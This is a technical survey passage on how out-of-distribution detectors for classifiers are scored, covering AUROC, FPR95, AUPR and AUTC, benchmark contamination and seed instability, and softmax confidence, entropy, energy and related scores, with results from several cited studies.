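FPR95 is the false-positive rate at the threshold where the true-positive rate is 95%. With OOD as the positive class, it is the share of ID images that the detector flags when it catches 95% of OOD images. With ID as the positive class, it is the share of OOD images that the detector lets through when it accepts 95% of ID images. The two versions use different points on the curve, and here they rank the detectors in opposite orders. In *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance*, Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund (2023) found both versions in the literature, along with papers that never state which class is positive.

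Partial AUROC is the area under only part of the ROC curve, usually the part below some limit on the false-positive rate. Dividing it by that limit gives the share of correctly ordered pairs when only the highest-scoring ID images count. With a limit of 10%, only the top tenth of ID images count, and for detector A these outscore every OOD image. The limit determines which detector has the larger partial area, with B ahead for any limit below 29% and A ahead for any limit above it.

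The ROC curves of real detectors can cross too. Szyc, Walkowiak and Maciejewski (2023), in *Why Out-of-Distribution Detection Experiments Are Not Reliable*, compared softmax confidence with MaxLogit, which scores an image by its largest logit. On one CIFAR-10 network with SVHN as the OOD set, softmax confidence had the higher AUROC (89.4% against 89.0%), but MaxLogit had the better FPR95 (59.9% against 65.7%). The paper does not state which class is positive.

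The results in *DCV-ROOD Evaluation Framework* (Urrea-Castaño, Segura-Kunsagi and colleagues, 2025) show a larger mismatch. With CIFAR-10 as ID and CIFAR-100 as OOD, the KLM detector has an AUROC of 0.79, but at a 5% false-positive rate it catches only 4.7% of the OOD images, slightly fewer than the 5% expected from flagging images at random.

Researchers who compare methods usually do not know which threshold later users will need. McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024) recommend AUROC for this situation in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, because correcting any one wrongly ordered pair raises it by the same amount. AUROC is a reasonable default for a general benchmark, but for someone who already knows how many false alarms the staff can handle, the true-positive rate at that number of false alarms is more useful.

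### Choosing a threshold without OOD data

When OOD is the positive class, the FPR95 threshold depends on the scores of the OOD test images, so a benchmark with several OOD sets uses a different threshold for each. This is a practical drawback because a deployed detector needs one threshold, chosen before anyone knows what OOD inputs will arrive.

Humblot-Renaux and colleagues show the effect with two detectors for CIFAR-10. ODIN perturbs each image slightly and then scores it by softmax confidence. SNGP is a network whose last layer approximates a Gaussian process. For each detector, they set a single threshold that flags 5% of ID images, then count the OOD images it misses.

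| Detector and measure | Tiny ImageNet | LSUN (scenes) | SVHN |
|---|---|---|---|
| ODIN, AUROC | 99.1% | 97.9% | 89.9% |
| ODIN, OOD images missed | 4.3% | 11.4% | 50.9% |
| SNGP, AUROC | 97.4% | 99.1% | 99.1% |
| SNGP, OOD images missed | 14.1% | 5.0% | 5.0% |

At this threshold, ODIN misses half the house numbers despite an AUROC of 89.9%. Using CIFAR-100 to tune the threshold instead reduces the misses to 17%, but ODIN then flags 19.6% of ID images.

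A detector can control its false-alarm rate using ID data alone. One method compares a new input's score with the scores of a held-out calibration set of ID images. If k of n calibration images score at least as high as the input, its conformal p-value is (1 + k)/(1 + n), and the detector flags the input if this p-value is at most the chosen false-alarm rate. With 999 calibration images and a rate of 1%, it flags an input if at most nine calibration images score as high or higher. Averaged over possible calibration sets, an ID input has at most a 1% chance of causing a false alarm.

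*Multiple Testing Framework for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Magesh, Veeravalli and colleagues, 2022) strengthens this guarantee so that it applies to the particular calibration set in use. It also combines several scores, because no single score did well on every kind of OOD input in its experiments. No comparable guarantee exists for the true-positive rate without some prior knowledge of the OOD inputs.

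### When OOD inputs are rare

Suppose one input in 1,000 is OOD, and a detector has a true-positive rate of 95% and a false-positive rate of 5%. Out of 100,000 inputs, 100 are OOD, and the detector flags 95 of them. It also flags 4,995 of the 99,900 ID inputs. Only 95 of the 5,090 flagged inputs, or 1.9%, are OOD. For half of the flagged inputs to be OOD, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about 0.1%.

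The share of alarms that are right is the precision. If π is the share of inputs that are OOD, then

precision = π × TPR / [π × TPR + (1 − π) × FPR],

where TPR and FPR are the true-positive and false-positive rates. AUROC does not depend on π, so it cannot warn about this problem. The precision-recall curve plots precision against recall, which is another name for the true-positive rate, and AUPR is the area under it. The usual estimate is average precision: go down the list of inputs from the highest score, note the precision at each OOD input, and average these values.

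In the earlier nine-image example, the precision at the four house numbers is 1, 1, 3/4 and 4/6, for an average of 0.85. If there were 100 copies of each ID photograph, the last two values would fall to 3/103 and 4/204, and the average precision to 0.51. The AUROC would still be 0.85. A detector that ranked every house number above every photograph would have an AUPR of 1 in both cases, and a useless score would have an AUPR of about π, the fraction of test images that are house numbers.

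McDermott and colleagues dispute the common conclusion that AUPR is the better measure when one class is rare. They show that one minus the AUROC is the false-positive rate averaged over thresholds set at the scores of the OOD inputs. One minus the AUPR averages the same rates after dividing each by the share of all inputs that score above its threshold and multiplying by 1 − π. That share is smaller at higher thresholds, so errors among the highest-scoring inputs count for more.

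Among the nine images, the house number at 0.6 is just below a photograph at 0.7, and the house number at 0.4 is just below a photograph at 0.5. Swapping either pair raises the AUROC to 0.90, but average precision rises to 0.92 if the higher pair is swapped and only to 0.89 if the lower pair is. McDermott and colleagues prove that this pattern holds for all such neighbouring pairs, however rare the positive class is. They conclude that the choice of measure should depend on which errors matter. AUPR suits a search for a few promising drug molecules, where each false positive leads to an expensive experiment. AUROC suits early cancer screening, where the main aim is to miss few cases.

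They also searched more than 1.5 million papers and found 424 that claim AUPR is better under class imbalance. Of these, 167 give no citation, and another 135 cite only papers that do not make the claim.

Later papers have not settled the matter. *VAE-Inf* (2026) repeats the claim that AUROC can mislead under severe imbalance because the abundant normal samples may dominate it. This argument is weak, since adding more ID inputs of the same kind leaves the AUROC unchanged. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (2024) points out that AUPR tends to be lower than AUROC for rare events because the two measure different things, so a lower AUPR does not show that AUROC is too high.

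*Wolff-Parkinson-White Detection at 471:1 Class Imbalance* (2026), a study of detecting a heart condition, gives a better reason for choosing average precision: a screening tool operates at the top of the ranked list. The paper still reports AUROC and warns that average precision is not comparable between datasets with different shares of positive cases. Operating at the top of the list implies a high threshold, whereas McDermott and colleagues expect a low one because missed cases are harmful. With 471 healthy people for each patient, though, a low threshold could produce more alarms than doctors can check.

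*Development and evaluation of CADe systems in low-prevalence setting* (2026), on detecting early oesophageal cancer, cites McDermott and colleagues and treats neither measure as generally preferable. It adds that neither shows the workload that false positives create. Assessing that workload requires the precision at the threshold in use, calculated with a realistic π.

McDermott and colleagues also warn about using AUPR when a detector serves several groups. Suppose two hospitals share a detector and one receives unfamiliar scans five times as often. Choosing the version with the highest AUPR tends to favour improvements at that hospital. In a simulation with positive rates of 5% and 1%, selecting for AUPR lowered the AUROC in the group with fewer positives. On four real datasets, the bias grew as the groups' positive rates diverged, and the results were mixed where the rates were similar.

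In OOD benchmarks, π comes from the sizes of the two datasets and usually has nothing to do with deployment. In the results of Urrea-Castaño and colleagues, a detector called fDBD, applied to a CIFAR-100 network, has an AUROC of 0.78 on textures and 0.74 on Tiny ImageNet, but its AUPR is 0.98 on textures and 0.49 on Tiny ImageNet. Differences in the ratio of ID to OOD images almost certainly account for most of the AUPR gap. AUPR also depends on which class is positive, so some papers report both AUPR-in, which treats ID as positive, and AUPR-out, which treats OOD as positive.

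### The gap between scores

Two detectors can both have an AUROC of 1 even if one gives ID images scores near 0 and OOD images scores near 1, while the other leaves only a tiny gap between the two groups' scores. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues argue that the first is safer to deploy. Many thresholds separate its scores correctly, whereas a small error in setting the second detector's threshold could cause many mistakes.

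They propose the Area Under the Threshold Curve (AUTC), for scores between 0 and 1:

1. Plot the false-positive rate against the threshold and find the area under the curve.
2. Do the same for the false-negative rate, the share of OOD inputs that the detector misses.
3. Average the two areas. Lower values are better.

The result has a simple form. The first area is the integral of P(X ≥ λ) from 0 to 1, where X is the score of a random ID input, and this equals the mean ID score. The second area is one minus the mean OOD score. Therefore

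AUTC = ½ × (1 + mean ID score − mean OOD score).

AUTC depends only on the distance between the mean ID and OOD scores. In the nine-image example, these means are 0.36 and 0.675, so the AUTC is 0.34. For Tiny ImageNet, ODIN has a better AUROC than SNGP but a worse AUTC (0.34 against 0.26, where lower is better). ODIN's mean ID score is 0.45, and SNGP's is 0.03.

The main objection to AUTC, which Humblot-Renaux and colleagues list among the limitations, is that it changes when the scores are rescaled. Squeezing the nine scores into the range from 0.50 to 0.51 raises the AUTC to almost 0.50, the value for a useless detector. Stretching them so that scores above 0.55 move close to 1 and the rest close to 0 lowers it to about 0.23. Neither change alters the order of any pair, and moving the threshold along with the scores gives the same decisions. Scores with no upper limit, such as distances,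 must first be mapped to the range from 0 to 1, and the choice of mapping affects the result.

AUTC also weights false alarms and misses equally, and it rewards scores near 0 and 1 even when a calibrated probability would lie in between. The concern behind it is reasonable, because new inputs may get scores in a gap where no test image scored, but stretching the scores to widen that gap does not make the detector more robust to such inputs. Testing one fixed threshold on several OOD sets, which Humblot-Renaux and colleagues also recommend, addresses the concern more directly.

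### Hand's argument about costs

In 2009 the statistician David Hand raised a different objection. Read as a measure of average loss, AUROC weights the two kinds of error differently for each classifier. Let a missed OOD input incur a loss of c and a false alarm a loss of 1 − c. Assume that p(t), the share of inputs with score t that are ID, falls as t rises.

1. Flagging an input with score t costs (1 − c) × p(t) on average. Letting it through costs c × (1 − p(t)). These are equal when c = p(t), so t is the best threshold for exactly that value of c.
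2. Now draw t at random from the scores of all inputs, ID and OOD together, and suppose that the costs are always those for which t is best. The average cost works out to 2π(1 − π)(1 − AUROC).
3. Ranking detectors by AUROC is therefore the same as ranking them by this average cost. But how often each value of c enters the average depends on how often p(t) takes that value, and this varies between detectors.

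For example, suppose half of all inputs are OOD and a detector produces only two scores. ID inputs make up 10% of the inputs with the higher score and 90% of those with the lower score. The average for this detector uses c = 0.1 half the time, where a false alarm is nine times as bad as a miss, and c = 0.9 the other half, where the reverse is true. For a detector with shares of 40% and 60%, the average uses only cases in which one error is 1.5 times as bad as the other. Hand objected that the relative severity of errors depends on the application, so it should not change with the detector. His alternative, the H-measure, uses the same distribution of c for every classifier.

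Peter Flach, José Hernández-Orallo and Cèsar Ferri replied in 2011 that the problem comes from assuming that users always choose the best threshold for their costs. If they instead draw the threshold from the scores without regard to the costs, then for any fixed distribution of costs, the average cost is π(1 − π)(1 − AUROC) plus a term that is the same for every detector. Another reply is that AUROC is not a measure of cost. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* takes this view of ranking measures in general, and AUROC can be interpreted as a share of pairs without specifying any costs.

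Hand's assumption is particularly hard to satisfy in OOD detection. To choose the best threshold, users would need to know p(t), which depends on how common OOD inputs are and the scores they receive. If users also knew how serious each type of error is for them, they could calculate each detector's expected loss directly and would not need AUROC.

### Near and far test sets

An AUROC also depends on which OOD images researchers choose. Szyc and colleagues summarise results from the 2022 version of the OpenOOD benchmark. With ImageNet as ID, the highest AUROC on the near sets was 80.8%, from a nearest-neighbour method. On the far sets it was 98.4%, from ViM, which combines logits with earlier activations.

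Far sets are not always easier to detect, as the CIFAR-100 network of Zhang and colleagues already showed. Urrea-Castaño and colleagues tested eight detectors on a vision transformer, a newer type of image network, trained on CIFAR-100. For five of them, handwritten digits were harder to detect than CIFAR-10 photographs. One detector, based on the distance to the average features of each class, had an AUROC of 0.82 on CIFAR-10 and 0.69 on the digits. Another, called Relation, had an AUROC of 0.64 on CIFAR-10 and 0.76 on the digits, so which of these two detectors looks better depends on the OOD set.

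They also trained the network on some OOD classes and tested it on other classes from the same dataset. This raised the AUROC of a score computed from the logits from 0.66 to 0.97 on digits, but only from 0.70 to 0.74 on CIFAR-10. The network probably learned what MNIST images look like in general, which helps with unseen digits but would not help with an unfamiliar dataset. CIFAR-10 looks too much like CIFAR-100 for a similar shortcut to work.

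### ID images inside the OOD set

OOD test sets sometimes contain ID images. Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein (2023), in *In or Out?*, found that in some OOD sets then used for ImageNet, more than half of the images contained objects from ImageNet's classes.

The effect follows from the rule for mixtures. Suppose a share c of the OOD set consists of ID images that score like any others. Each of these wins half its pairs against ID test images, while the genuine OOD images win a share A. The measured AUROC is then

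(1 − c)A + c/2.

If c is 0.5, a true AUROC of 0.95 becomes 0.725, and even a perfect detector reaches only 0.75. Contamination also multiplies the difference in AUROC between any two detectors by 1 − c, so at this level a real improvement of four points would appear as two.

The formula assumes that the misplaced images score like the ID test images, but they may not, because they come from another dataset and may differ in style, cropping or image quality. A detector that reacts to those differences could flag the misplaced images as OOD and reach a measured AUROC close to 1, while a perfect detector of new classes would stay at 0.75. Contamination can therefore reverse the ranking of two detectors as well as shrink the gap between their scores. To avoid contamination, Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein built an OOD set called NINCO and, according to the workshop version of *In or Out?*, checked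 that none of its images contained ID objects.

### Retraining the same network

Details of the classifier can change how OOD detection methods rank, even when they barely affect the classifier's accuracy. Szyc and colleagues trained three publicly available versions of a ResNet on CIFAR-10. Their accuracies were 94.5%, 93.6% and 92.9%, but with SVHN as the OOD set, MaxLogit had AUROCs of 89.0%, 80.1% and 70.1%. A method based on distances to nearby training images was best for the first two versions, and a measure of local density was best for the third.

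They then trained one ResNet ten times, changing only the random seed. Its accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.3 percentage points. The AUROC of the nearest-neighbour method on SVHN varied by 50 points between the best and worst runs, and its rank among seven detectors ranged from first to last. The AUROC of softmax confidence varied by only 3.3 points. With CIFAR-100 as the OOD set, softmax confidence and MaxLogit each varied by less than 1.5 points and kept the same ranks in all ten runs.

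So most of the instability on CIFAR-10 was in detectors that use the activations of earlier layers. Szyc and colleagues suggest that retraining preserves the boundaries between classes, which determine accuracy, but moves features around within those boundaries. Scores based on logits can also be unstable. On a text classifier, the AUROC of softmax confidence varied by 36 points across eight seeds while accuracy stayed near 97.5%.

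Dividing the ID images differently between training and testing had a similar effect. Over ten such splits with SVHN as the OOD set, four different detectors came first at least once. By contrast, drawing a different sample of 10,000 OOD images from the same dataset changed AUROCs by about one point. In the 2022 OpenOOD results, the best detector led the second best by between 0.1 and 2.5 points, much less than many of these variations. A single training run is therefore poor evidence for a lead of that size.

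Repeating experiments many times takes a lot of computation, so Urrea-Castaño and colleagues propose a form of cross-validation that takes less. They divide the ID images into groups that each contain every class, and the OOD images into groups that each contain different classes, then rotate which groups they use for testing. As a reference, they repeated each experiment with 100 random splits and tested which detectors differed significantly in AUROC. At the 5% level, cross-validation found each of these differences in an average of 9.2 out of ten attempts. The procedure also keeps OOD classes that a detector has trained on out of its test set.

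### Labels that track time

A test set can also give a high AUROC when there is nothing to detect. *OOD-RL-Bench* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026) tested detectors on a program that had learned to land a simulated spacecraft. Each run lasted up to 500 steps. A fault, such as a stuck engine or a noisy sensor, began at step 166, and every later step counted as OOD.

To check this design, they applied the same labels to runs without any fault. A detector based on how quickly similar trajectories move apart still had an AUROC of 0.81, because its scores tended to be higher later in a run and the later steps were the ones labeled OOD. Five other detectors had AUROCs between 0.64 and 0.68. The bias went the other way for a detector based on estimated density, which had an AUROC of 0.38, so the same labels would tend to hide its real detections.

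Mittag and colleagues solved this by comparing scores after the start of a fault with scores from the same steps of an undisturbed run with the same random seed. The trajectory detector's average AUROC over nine kinds of fault fell from 0.90 to 0.54. The average for PEDM, a detector that compares each step with the predictions of a learned model of the spacecraft's motion, fell only from 0.94 to 0.87 and was the highest.

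PEDM was also the slowest to raise an alarm, taking on average 272 of the 334 steps available after a fault began. Its alarm threshold was the highest score it had given to held-out ID data. A detector based on summary statistics of recent steps had a slightly lower AUROC of 0.84 but took 49 steps.

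## Softmax confidence and softmax entropy from a single network

The simplest scores use only the class probabilities of one ordinary classifier. If a network with K classes gives an image the softmax probabilities p₁, …, p_K, the image's softmax confidence c and softmax entropy H are

c = max pₖ and H = −Σ pₖ log pₖ.

The corresponding OOD scores are −c and H. When all K classes are equally likely, confidence is at its minimum of 1/K and entropy is at its maximum of log K. When one class has all the probability, confidence is 1 and entropy is 0. With natural logarithms, entropy is measured in nats, and its maximum for ten classes is 2.30 nats. In the earlier example, where a network labelled a house number "truck" with 94% confidence, the entropy of the network's output is 0.34 nats.

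### When the two scores disagree

With only two classes, the probabilities are c and 1 − c, where c is the confidence, so entropy depends on confidence alone. The derivative of entropy with respect to c is −log[c/(1 − c)], which is negative whenever c is above one half, so higher confidence always means lower entropy. The two scores therefore rank every pair of images the same way, and their AUROCs are equal on any data.

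Confidence and entropy can rank two images in opposite orders with as few as three classes. Suppose one image has probabilities (0.5, 0.5, 0) and another has (0.6, 0.2, 0.2). The first has lower confidence, so −c ranks it as more likely OOD. But its entropy is 0.69 nats, against 0.95 for the second, so H ranks the second as more likely OOD. The rankings differ because confidence depends only on the largest probability, while entropy also rises as the remaining probability spreads over more classes.

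Confidence and entropy can disagree more as the number of classes, K, grows. At a given confidence c of at least one half, entropy is lowest when one other class has all the remaining probability and highest when the other K − 1 classes share it equally. These extremes differ by (1 − c) log(K − 1). At a confidence of 0.6, entropy can range from 0.67 to 1.55 nats with ten classes, and up to 3.44 nats with 1,000. At a confidence of 0.99, the extremes differ by at most 0.07 nats even with 1,000 classes.

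Which score has the higher AUROC depends on the images. If the ID set contains many animals that could be either a cat or a dog, while the network spreads its probability over many classes for OOD images, entropy has the higher AUROC. If the network instead tends to split its probability between two classes for OOD images, confidence may do better.

Some detectors measure how far the probabilities are from uniform. The Kullback–Leibler divergence of p from the uniform distribution is Σ pₖ log(K pₖ), which equals log K − H. Since log K is the same for every image, this divergence ranks images in the reverse order of entropy, and negating it gives the same AUROC as entropy. Hendrycks and Gimpel tried this divergence and found that its AUROCs were highly correlated with those of softmax confidence. Swapping the two distributions gives a divergence that depends on the average of log pₖ and can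 rank images differently.

### Other entropies

Shannon entropy, the formula above, belongs to a larger family. The Rényi entropy of order α is

log(Σ pₖ^α) / (1 − α).

The Rényi entropy of order α approaches Shannon entropy as α approaches 1. At α = 2 it is −log Σ pₖ², called collision entropy. As α goes to infinity it approaches −log c, which ranks images exactly as softmax confidence does. For the image with probabilities (0.5, 0.5, 0), the Rényi entropy is 0.69 at every positive order. For (0.6, 0.2, 0.2), it falls from 0.95 at order 1 to 0.82 at order 2 and 0.51 in the limit. The two images swap ranks at an order of about 3.6.

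Small orders give more weight to unlikely classes. The generalised entropy known as GEN does too. It sums pₖ^γ(1 − pₖ)^γ over the M most likely classes, with γ between 0 and 1. If γ is 0.1, a class with a probability of 0.001 contributes 0.50 to the sum, and a class with a probability of 0.5 contributes 0.87. Their contributions to Shannon entropy are 0.007 and 0.35. Guessing entropy is simpler to interpret. It is the expected number of guesses needed to find the class when guessing from the most likely to the least. It is 1.5 for the evenly split image and 1.6 for the other, so it ranks the two images in the same order as Shannon entropy. With only two classes, all these entropies give the same order as confidence.

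### The first experiments

In 2016, Hendrycks and Gimpel tested softmax confidence on image and text classifiers. They used 40-layer residual networks for CIFAR and a network with three layers of 256 units for MNIST. They trained one text network to label the part of speech of each word in *Wall Street Journal* articles, then tested whether its confidence could distinguish those words from words in tweets and weblogs.

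| ID data | OOD data | AUROC | Mean confidence on OOD data |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SUN (scenes) | 95% | 72% |
| CIFAR-100 | SUN | 91% | 56% |
| CIFAR-100 | Gaussian noise | 88% | 77% |
| MNIST | Omniglot (handwritten characters) | 96% | 86% |
| MNIST | notMNIST (printed characters) | 85% | 92% |
| MNIST | Gaussian noise | 90% | 91% |
| Newswire | Tweets | 80% | 81% |
| Newswire | Weblogs | 61% | 93% |

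The weblogs were hard to detect because their style is close to that of newswire.

Softmax confidence can rank images well even when it is misleading as a probability of being correct. The MNIST network gave Gaussian noise a mean confidence of 91%, although the images contained no digits. Real digits usually received even higher confidence, so the AUROC was still 90%. The AUROC depends on confidence on both ID and OOD data. The MNIST network was more confident about Omniglot characters than the CIFAR-100 network was about noise, but it separated Omniglot from MNIST better than the CIFAR-100 network separated noise from CIFAR-100.

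These AUROCs may be slightly too high. The paper describes the ID set once as all test images and once as only the correctly classified ones. The second description seems to be right, because the AUPRs listed for a random detector imply fewer ID images for CIFAR-100 than for CIFAR-10, although both test sets contain 10,000. Misclassified images tend to have low confidence, so leaving them out makes the ID set easier to separate from the OOD set.

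### Why softmax confidence works at all

Nothing in ordinary training asks a classifier to be less confident about unfamiliar images. Pearce, Brintrup and Zhu (2021), in *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty*, offer an explanation based on the network's last layer. Let z be the list of activations that enter this layer, and wₖ the list of weights for class k. Ignoring a small constant, the logit for class k is

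|wₖ| |z| cos θₖ,

where |z| is the length of z and θₖ is the angle between z and wₖ. Confidence therefore depends on how strong the activations are and on how well their direction matches one class.

Training tends to give each class a weight vector of roughly the same length, with roughly equal angles between the vectors, and to cluster each class's activations around the direction of its weight vector. With three classes and weight vectors of length 1, the vectors point 120 degrees apart. Activations of length 4 that point towards one class give logits of 4, −2 and −2 and a confidence of 99.5%. Halving their length lowers the confidence to 91%. Keeping the length at 4 but turning them halfway towards a second class lowers it to 50%.

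OOD images often produce weaker or misdirected activations. A network trained on digits learns to extract the strokes and loops that distinguish one digit from another. A picture of a shirt has few of these features, or has them in unusual combinations. Pearce and colleagues tested this filtering effect by feeding more than 100 million random black-and-white patterns to a network trained on small images of digits. The patterns that the network classified with the highest confidence were noisy but contained features that resembled digits.

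A separate experiment tested the arrangement of the weights by training a small network on three MNIST digits, with its last-layer weights either frozen in various positions or left trainable. Every version reached about 99.5% accuracy, but only the evenly spaced and trainable weights gave high AUROCs for distinguishing the digits from pictures of clothing.

Critics of softmax confidence often point to two-dimensional plots in which a network becomes more confident as inputs move farther from its training data. This happens because, in many networks, multiplying an input by a large number roughly multiplies the activations too. Pearce and colleagues reply that such plots are a poor guide to images, because pixel values are bounded and a two-dimensional problem leaves little for the network to filter out. Their argument applies better to unfamiliar photographs than to inputs with no fixed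 range, such as some sensor readings.

### Where it fails

Pearce and colleagues also measured what goes wrong by training a ResNet-18 on each of five datasets in turn, using the other four as OOD data. They tested confidence, entropy and a density score. For the density score, they fitted a mixture of Gaussians to the last-layer activations of the training images and flagged images whose activations were improbable under that mixture.

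| ID data | AUROC, confidence | AUROC, entropy | AUROC, density |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 96.3% | 96.3% | 99.5% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 87.4% | 88.7% | 98.5% |
| SVHN | 90.7% | 90.9% | 93.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | 85.4% | 85.7% | 89.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | 78.6% | 80.6% | 82.5% |
| Average | 87.7% | 88.4% | 92.6% |

The density score beats entropy by an average of 4.2 points. Pearce and colleagues attribute this difference to OOD images whose activations lie far from any training class but still produce high confidence, and to ambiguous ID images that rightly receive low confidence. They attribute the 7.4 points between the density score and a perfect AUROC to overlap, meaning that the network gives some ID and OOD images nearly the same last-layer activations, so no score computed from those activations can separate them. The 7.4-point figure is probably too high, because any flaw in the density estimate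 also counts as overlap.

Viceroy butterflies are an example of overlap, because they are not an ImageNet class but look very much like monarchs, which are. Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv (2023), in *A framework for benchmarking class-out-of-distribution detection and its application to ImageNet*, found that all 525 of their classifiers labelled more than half of the viceroy images as monarchs. If a network has not learned the black line across the hindwing that distinguishes viceroys from monarchs, using entropy instead of confidence will not help.

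Pre-training can reduce overlap by giving the network a wider range of features. Pearce and colleagues fine-tuned a network pre-trained on ImageNet on satellite images, cancer images, pets, flowers and beans, and the average AUROC was 99.0% for confidence, 99.5% for entropy and 100.0% for density. But these five datasets have little in common, so the experiment does not show how well pre-training separates similar classes.

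Another possible cause of failure is saturation, where many confidences round to exactly 1. Dividing all logits by a constant, called the temperature, before applying softmax spreads these values out again. A temperature of 10 made no difference for the ResNet-18 networks but raised the average AUROC of entropy from 99.5% to 99.7% for the pre-trained ones.

With more than two classes, temperature can also reorder images whose confidences were not tied. Logits of (2, 0, 0) give a confidence of 0.79, and logits of (1, 0, −6) give 0.73. At a temperature of 10, the confidences become 0.38 and 0.42. As temperature rises, confidence depends less on the gap between the highest and second-highest logits and more on the gap between the highest logit and the mean. The AUROC for softmax confidence therefore depends on the temperature, which is 1 unless a paper specifies otherwise.

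### What softmax discards

Because softmax depends only on the differences between logits, (10, 5) and (5, 0) both give probabilities of 99.3% and 0.7%, and every score based on probabilities treats the two images as tied. Two other scores use the logits directly:

- **Maximum logit:** −max zₖ, where zₖ is the logit for class k.
- **Energy:** E = −T log Σ exp(zₖ/T), where T is a temperature, usually 1.

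Because of the minus signs, a higher score again means the image is more likely OOD. The maximum logit scores for the two images are −10 and −5, and their energies are −10.007 and −5.007. Both scores rank the image with the smaller logits as more likely OOD, which agrees with the observation that unfamiliar images often produce weaker activations.

At T = 1, the three scores are linked by log c = E + max zₖ. *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* (Liu, Owens and colleagues, 2020) uses this identity to argue for energy. ID images tend to have a higher maximum logit and a lower energy, so adding the two cancels part of the information in each. By the same identity, energy and the maximum logit score differ only by log c. They are almost equal when confidence is near 1, but can disagree when several logits are high. For example, the maximum logit ranks logits of (5, 5) as more likely OOD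 than (5.5, 0), but energy does the opposite, because two high logits lower the energy more than one does.

Liu and colleagues also argue that energy is aligned with the probability density of the inputs, so that high energy indicates an improbable image. Ordinary training does not guarantee this. The cross-entropy loss depends only on softmax probabilities, so adding the same constant to all of an image's logits changes its energy but not the loss. The constant can be any number and can differ between images, so the same loss is compatible with arbitrary energies. If energy separates ID from OOD images, it must be because of the network's structure and how training reached its solution.

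As an illustration, Liu and colleagues compare a CIFAR-10 photograph with a house number. The confidences are 1.0 and 0.99, while the energies are −11.19 and −7.11. The gap in energy is much larger, but both scores put the pair in the right order, and AUROC gives no extra credit for a larger gap. The results on whole datasets are mixed:

| OOD data | AUROC, confidence | AUROC, energy | FPR95, confidence | FPR95, energy |
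|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 91.9% | 91.0% | 48.5% | 35.6% |
| Textures | 88.5% | 85.2% | 59.3% | 52.8% |
| iSUN (scenes) | 89.8% | 92.6% | 56.0% | 33.7% |
| Average of six sets | 90.9% | 91.9% | 51.0% | 33.0% |

FPR95 here treats ID as the positive class. The paper emphasises that energy reduces FPR95 by 18 points on average, but energy raises the average AUROC by only one point. On SVHN and textures, energy improves FPR95 but lowers the AUROC.

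Extra training data affected AUROC more than the choice of score did. After fine-tuning with a large collection of auxiliary OOD images, the average AUROC was 98.9% for the energy method and 98.3% for a comparable softmax method.

### Comparisons across many networks

In Pearce and colleagues' experiments, entropy matched or beat confidence on every dataset, usually by less than two points. Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv (2022) made a larger comparison in *Which Models Are Innately Best at Uncertainty Estimation?*, testing 484 ImageNet classifiers. They have since replaced this paper with two others, including the 2023 study of 525 classifiers.

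Both studies construct OOD sets of increasing difficulty for each network. They start with thousands of classes from a larger version of ImageNet and remove any that overlap with the 1,000 training classes. They then sort the remaining classes by the network's average confidence on a sample of images from each, and form 11 groups of 1,000 classes, from easiest to hardest. They test on separate images from the same classes.

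The 2023 study sorted the classes again by entropy before testing entropy. Keeping the groups chosen by confidence could have given entropy an unfair advantage, since the hardest groups would consist of classes on which confidence fails. ImageNet-O, an earlier test set, shows how strong this kind of bias can be. Its images were selected to be hard for a ResNet-50 using softmax confidence, and every other model in the 2023 study had a higher AUROC on it than ResNet-50 did. The drawback of sorting again is that confidence and entropy are no longer tested on the same OOD images, only on sets of equal relative difficulty.

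In the 2022 study, switching from confidence to entropy improved the AUROC of the median network at eight of the 11 levels. The exceptions were levels 7, 8 and 9, which are among the hardest. Entropy also helped in most cases in the 2023 study.

The maximum logit had less predictable effects. It lowered the AUROC of most networks in the 2023 study but raised that of the large vision transformer ViT-L/32-384 by 10.6%, to the highest of any network and score tested. ViT-L/32-384 also had the highest AUROC with every other score. Someone choosing a detector may therefore gain more from a better network than from a better score, although the score still needs to be tested on that network.

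### Simple scores against newer ones

Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, compared 22 scores, including confidence, maximum logit, energy and all the entropies above. They used VGG-13, an older type of image network, trained from scratch, and a vision transformer fine-tuned from pre-trained weights. The ID sets were CIFAR-10, two versions of CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet. They grouped the OOD sets into near, middle and far by their distance from the ID data, measured using features from CLIP, a separate network trained on images and text.

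They report AURC and AUGRC instead of AUROC. Suppose a user accepts inputs in order, starting with the most confident. AUGRC is the share of all inputs that are both accepted and wrong, averaged over every possible cut-off. In their OOD tests, the only wrong inputs are OOD images, because they leave out misclassified ID images. If a share π of the inputs is OOD, this average works out to

AUGRC = π(1 − π)(1 − AUROC) + π²/2.

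On any one test set, AUGRC ranks scores in the same order as AUROC. AURC divides the errors at each cut-off by the share of inputs accepted, which gives more weight to errors among the most confident inputs.

The best scores depended on the task. For finding the classifier's mistakes on ID images, generalised entropy and softmax confidence were among the best on both types of network. For detecting near OOD images on VGG-13, energy and maximum logit were most consistently among the best. As the OOD images became less similar to the training data, scores based on the geometry of the activations did best. Two of these are CTM, which measures the angle between an image's activations and the weights of the closest class, and fDBD, which measures an image's distance to the boundaries between classes, relative to its distance from the average training image.

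Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier suggest that the length of the activations explains this change. A far OOD image with unusually strong activations can have large logits, so energy and maximum logit wrongly mark it as ID. The strength of the activations does not affect their angle to the class weights. The explanation is plausible, but they describe this part of their analysis as exploratory.

On the vision transformer, no single family of scores led for near OOD images. For middle and far OOD images, the leaders were mostly scores that measure how much of an image's activations lies outside the directions common in the training data. Rényi entropy did not reach any of the leading groups on this network, even with the activation filtering that improved other scores. Guessing entropy was among the leaders only for far OOD images with Tiny ImageNet as the ID dataset.

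The simple scores remain competitive, but none is a safe default for every network. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier report that Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026) compared 21 detectors across 56 versions of ResNet-50 with different training recipes and found that none was always best. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier tried to predict which scores would suit a network from the geometry of its activations on training data, without any OOD images. Predictions learned from VGG-13 worked well for ResNet-18, but on 47 ImageNet networks the predicted shortlist of scores did only about as well as a random one of the same size.

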